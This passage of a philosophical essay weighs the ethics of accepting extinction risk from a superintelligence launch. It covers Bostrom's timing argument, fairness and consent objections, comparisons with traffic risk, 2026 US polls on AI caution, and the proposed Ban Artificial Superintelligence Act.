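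The argument depends on who counts as badly off. The old get priority if it is people with few years left, and the young do if it is people who have lived few years so far. Bostrom considers the second measure mistaken. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom denies that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived a shorter time.

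The "full cup" view, which holds that a life of about seventy years is complete, would reverse Bostrom's conclusion. The old would have little left to lose or gain, while a failed launch would take most of a normal life from the young. The young would therefore get priority, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be much later.

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view on the grounds that later years could be excellent if people were in good health. This does not answer the "fair innings" view from bioethics, which he mentions in a footnote. On that view, people who will otherwise miss a normal lifespan have a special claim to help, even though later years are valuable too. Someone could expect to enjoy their eighties and still think it unfair to pursue those years by endangering children. But fairness can also be a reason against delay, since a dying child has the same special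 claim and might need the AI to reach a normal lifespan.

The poor gain only if the benefits reach them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but his paper leaves out questions of how the benefits would be distributed. His case for speed on behalf of the poor is therefore incomplete. Suppose that the risk is 10% and that a person with 40 years left has only some chance of receiving the treatment after a success. If the treatment brings 1,400 years, a chance of one in 300 is enough to make the launch a good bet for that person. If it adds only 20 years, the chance must be at least 22%.

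So developers need a credible plan for sharing the benefits if success would be modest, but if it would be enormous, even a slim chance of access makes the expected value positive. Hansson's fairness condition is stricter. By this calculation, a system that gave the treatment to nearly everyone in California and to one person in 300 in Chad would benefit both groups, but hardly anyone would call it fair.

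### How AI differs from everyday risks

Decker replies that people endanger one another all the time without asking. They might run somebody over on the way to work, pass on the flu in conversation or even catch an illness that leads to human extinction. He concludes that risking other people's deaths cannot by itself be wrong, and that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

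He is right that nobody can have an absolute right against being put at risk. The figures also support him, at least for risks of around 1%. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000, which is roughly 1% over a 70-year lifetime. A 1% risk from AI would therefore be about as dangerous to each of us as a lifetime of traffic. For someone who has already lived most of that lifetime, the AI risk would be greater than the remaining risk from traffic, because it comes all at once.

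But Decker is wrong that the argument must then be about numbers alone. Hansson decides which risks to allow by asking who benefits, whether the danger is mutual and whether the arrangement is fair. A person can object to a factory that poisons one village for another's profit without believing that only results matter.

AI might differ from traffic in the scale of the risk and in people's inability to opt out. Scale matters less to the individual, who is equally dead whether one person or eight billion die in the same way, but more to people who care about what they leave behind, since a crash victim's children and work survive. The inability to opt out doesn't clearly set AI apart. Hardly anyone can avoid all traffic, and nobody can avoid polluted air or the climate, yet we don't conclude that governments may never permit a factory.

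Irreversibility is the most important difference. People tolerate traffic partly because they can change its rules. After too many deaths, a government can lower the speed limit or close a road, so people who were never asked about the risk can still vote to reduce it. Extinction would remove that chance. It would also make compensation impossible, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that people often treat compensation as part of what justifies everyday risks. An injured pedestrian, for example, can claim on the driver's insurance.

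### Whether a bigger prize can override a right

If the right not to be endangered has exceptions, a large enough benefit might be one of them. One could also set a probability below which the right no longer applies. Hansson reports Robert Nozick's objection that a rights tradition has no natural place for such a limit, since it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, is more optimistic that rights-based ethics can explain which risks are acceptable.

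It matters whether the benefit goes to the people at risk. In the earlier case where only one person in ten gets the longer life, the break-even risk is still 77%. If people know in advance who that tenth will be, the other nine-tenths gain nothing from the launch, even if the benefit is a thousand times larger. A right against endangerment protects them from a calculation that weighs other people's gains against the risk to them. When the people at risk would receive the benefit, a larger upside weakens their complaint but does not replace their permission.

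Emergencies can excuse acting without permission. Surgeons, for example, operate on unconscious patients who would otherwise die. Similarly, if an asteroid were going to destroy the Earth next week and only an untested AI had a chance of deflecting it, few people would insist on a referendum first. The upside in the asteroid case is large enough to override people's right to be asked, but it matters just as much that there is no time to ask them and that almost everyone would say yes.

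Defenders of speed could argue that ageing is an emergency too, because about 62 million people would die during a one-year campaign before a vote. Those deaths are a strong reason to ask quickly, but they do little to justify not asking, since developers could seek agreement while they are still building and testing the system. If the upside is as large and as likely as developers say, they should be able to persuade most people to accept the risk.

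### What people say they would accept

Recent American polls show a strong preference for caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation.

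Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific advances.

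Fewer surveys ask about superintelligence itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI systems. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building such systems soon, found that Americans saw the general promise of AI but were wary of systems meant to rival or exceed top human experts. The institute describes this survey as the first large one on the subject.

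Americans are divided over whether any benefit could justify creating AI. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits. However, the statement was about AI in general, and someone who accepts chatbots might reject a superintelligence.

None of these questions gives a probability of extinction or the size of a benefit, so the answers do not show anyone's break-even risk. Decker believes people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, while Häggström expects them to find the offer absurd. In a better survey, researchers could ask people to choose between launching an AI with a stated risk, waiting a stated time for a safer one, and never launching. They could then vary the numbers, as health economists do when asking patients about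 risky treatments.

The polls are also weak evidence of informed consent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Perhaps voters who thought extinction likely but did not prioritize AI did not quite believe their own answer, or thought that politicians could do nothing. Either way, a politician elected that summer could hardly have claimed a mandate to accept or refuse the risk.

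### How humanity could agree or refuse

Häggström's request for a solid majority of the world's population is far more demanding than any national vote. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even a unanimous American referendum would leave the other 96% without a say. No institution can hold a world referendum. The nearest practical substitute would be a treaty that elected governments negotiated after election campaigns on the subject, although many people live under governments they did not choose.

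A majority can also impose a risk on a minority with more to lose. If success would add 20 years to each person's life and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, a launch would raise the life expectancy of everyone with fewer than 47 years left. That includes most adults but hardly any children. If adults voted only in their own interests, they could approve a gamble that shortened their children's life expectancy. Most parents would not vote so selfishly, but the example suggests that a fair procedure requires either a supermajority or some protection for people too young to vote.

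Voters would have to decide both how much risk to accept and what counts as success. Hendrycks argues in AI Frontiers that letting a moral outlook that most people reject guide the technology would be "profoundly undemocratic". A company that valued happy machines as much as happy people might sincerely report an enormous upside that most people would not consider a benefit.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an attempt to outlaw taking this risk. In a statement from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to a few technology companies and says that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future".

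The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, this covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

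When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its level of support unclear, and it has not become law. The polls suggest why the bill might divide people who agree about the danger. Over half of voters in the study that Mousicos describes opposed building superintelligence, but more of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down than to stop. The bill's ban is also permanent, which goes further than a halt until someone can evaluate safety.

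A ban is also imposed on people who have not agreed to it. A patient with five years left might accept a 20% risk for the chance of a cure, but the law would forbid anyone to offer that chance. On an ethics of rights, the patient's complaint is weaker than that of someone whom a launch would kill, because a right not to be endangered does not include a right to have others build a dangerous machine on one's behalf. A contractualist who compares only what each person stands to lose may find the patient's complaint stronger. Congress could repeal the ban if a safer design appeared or voters changed their minds, but the patient might die before then.
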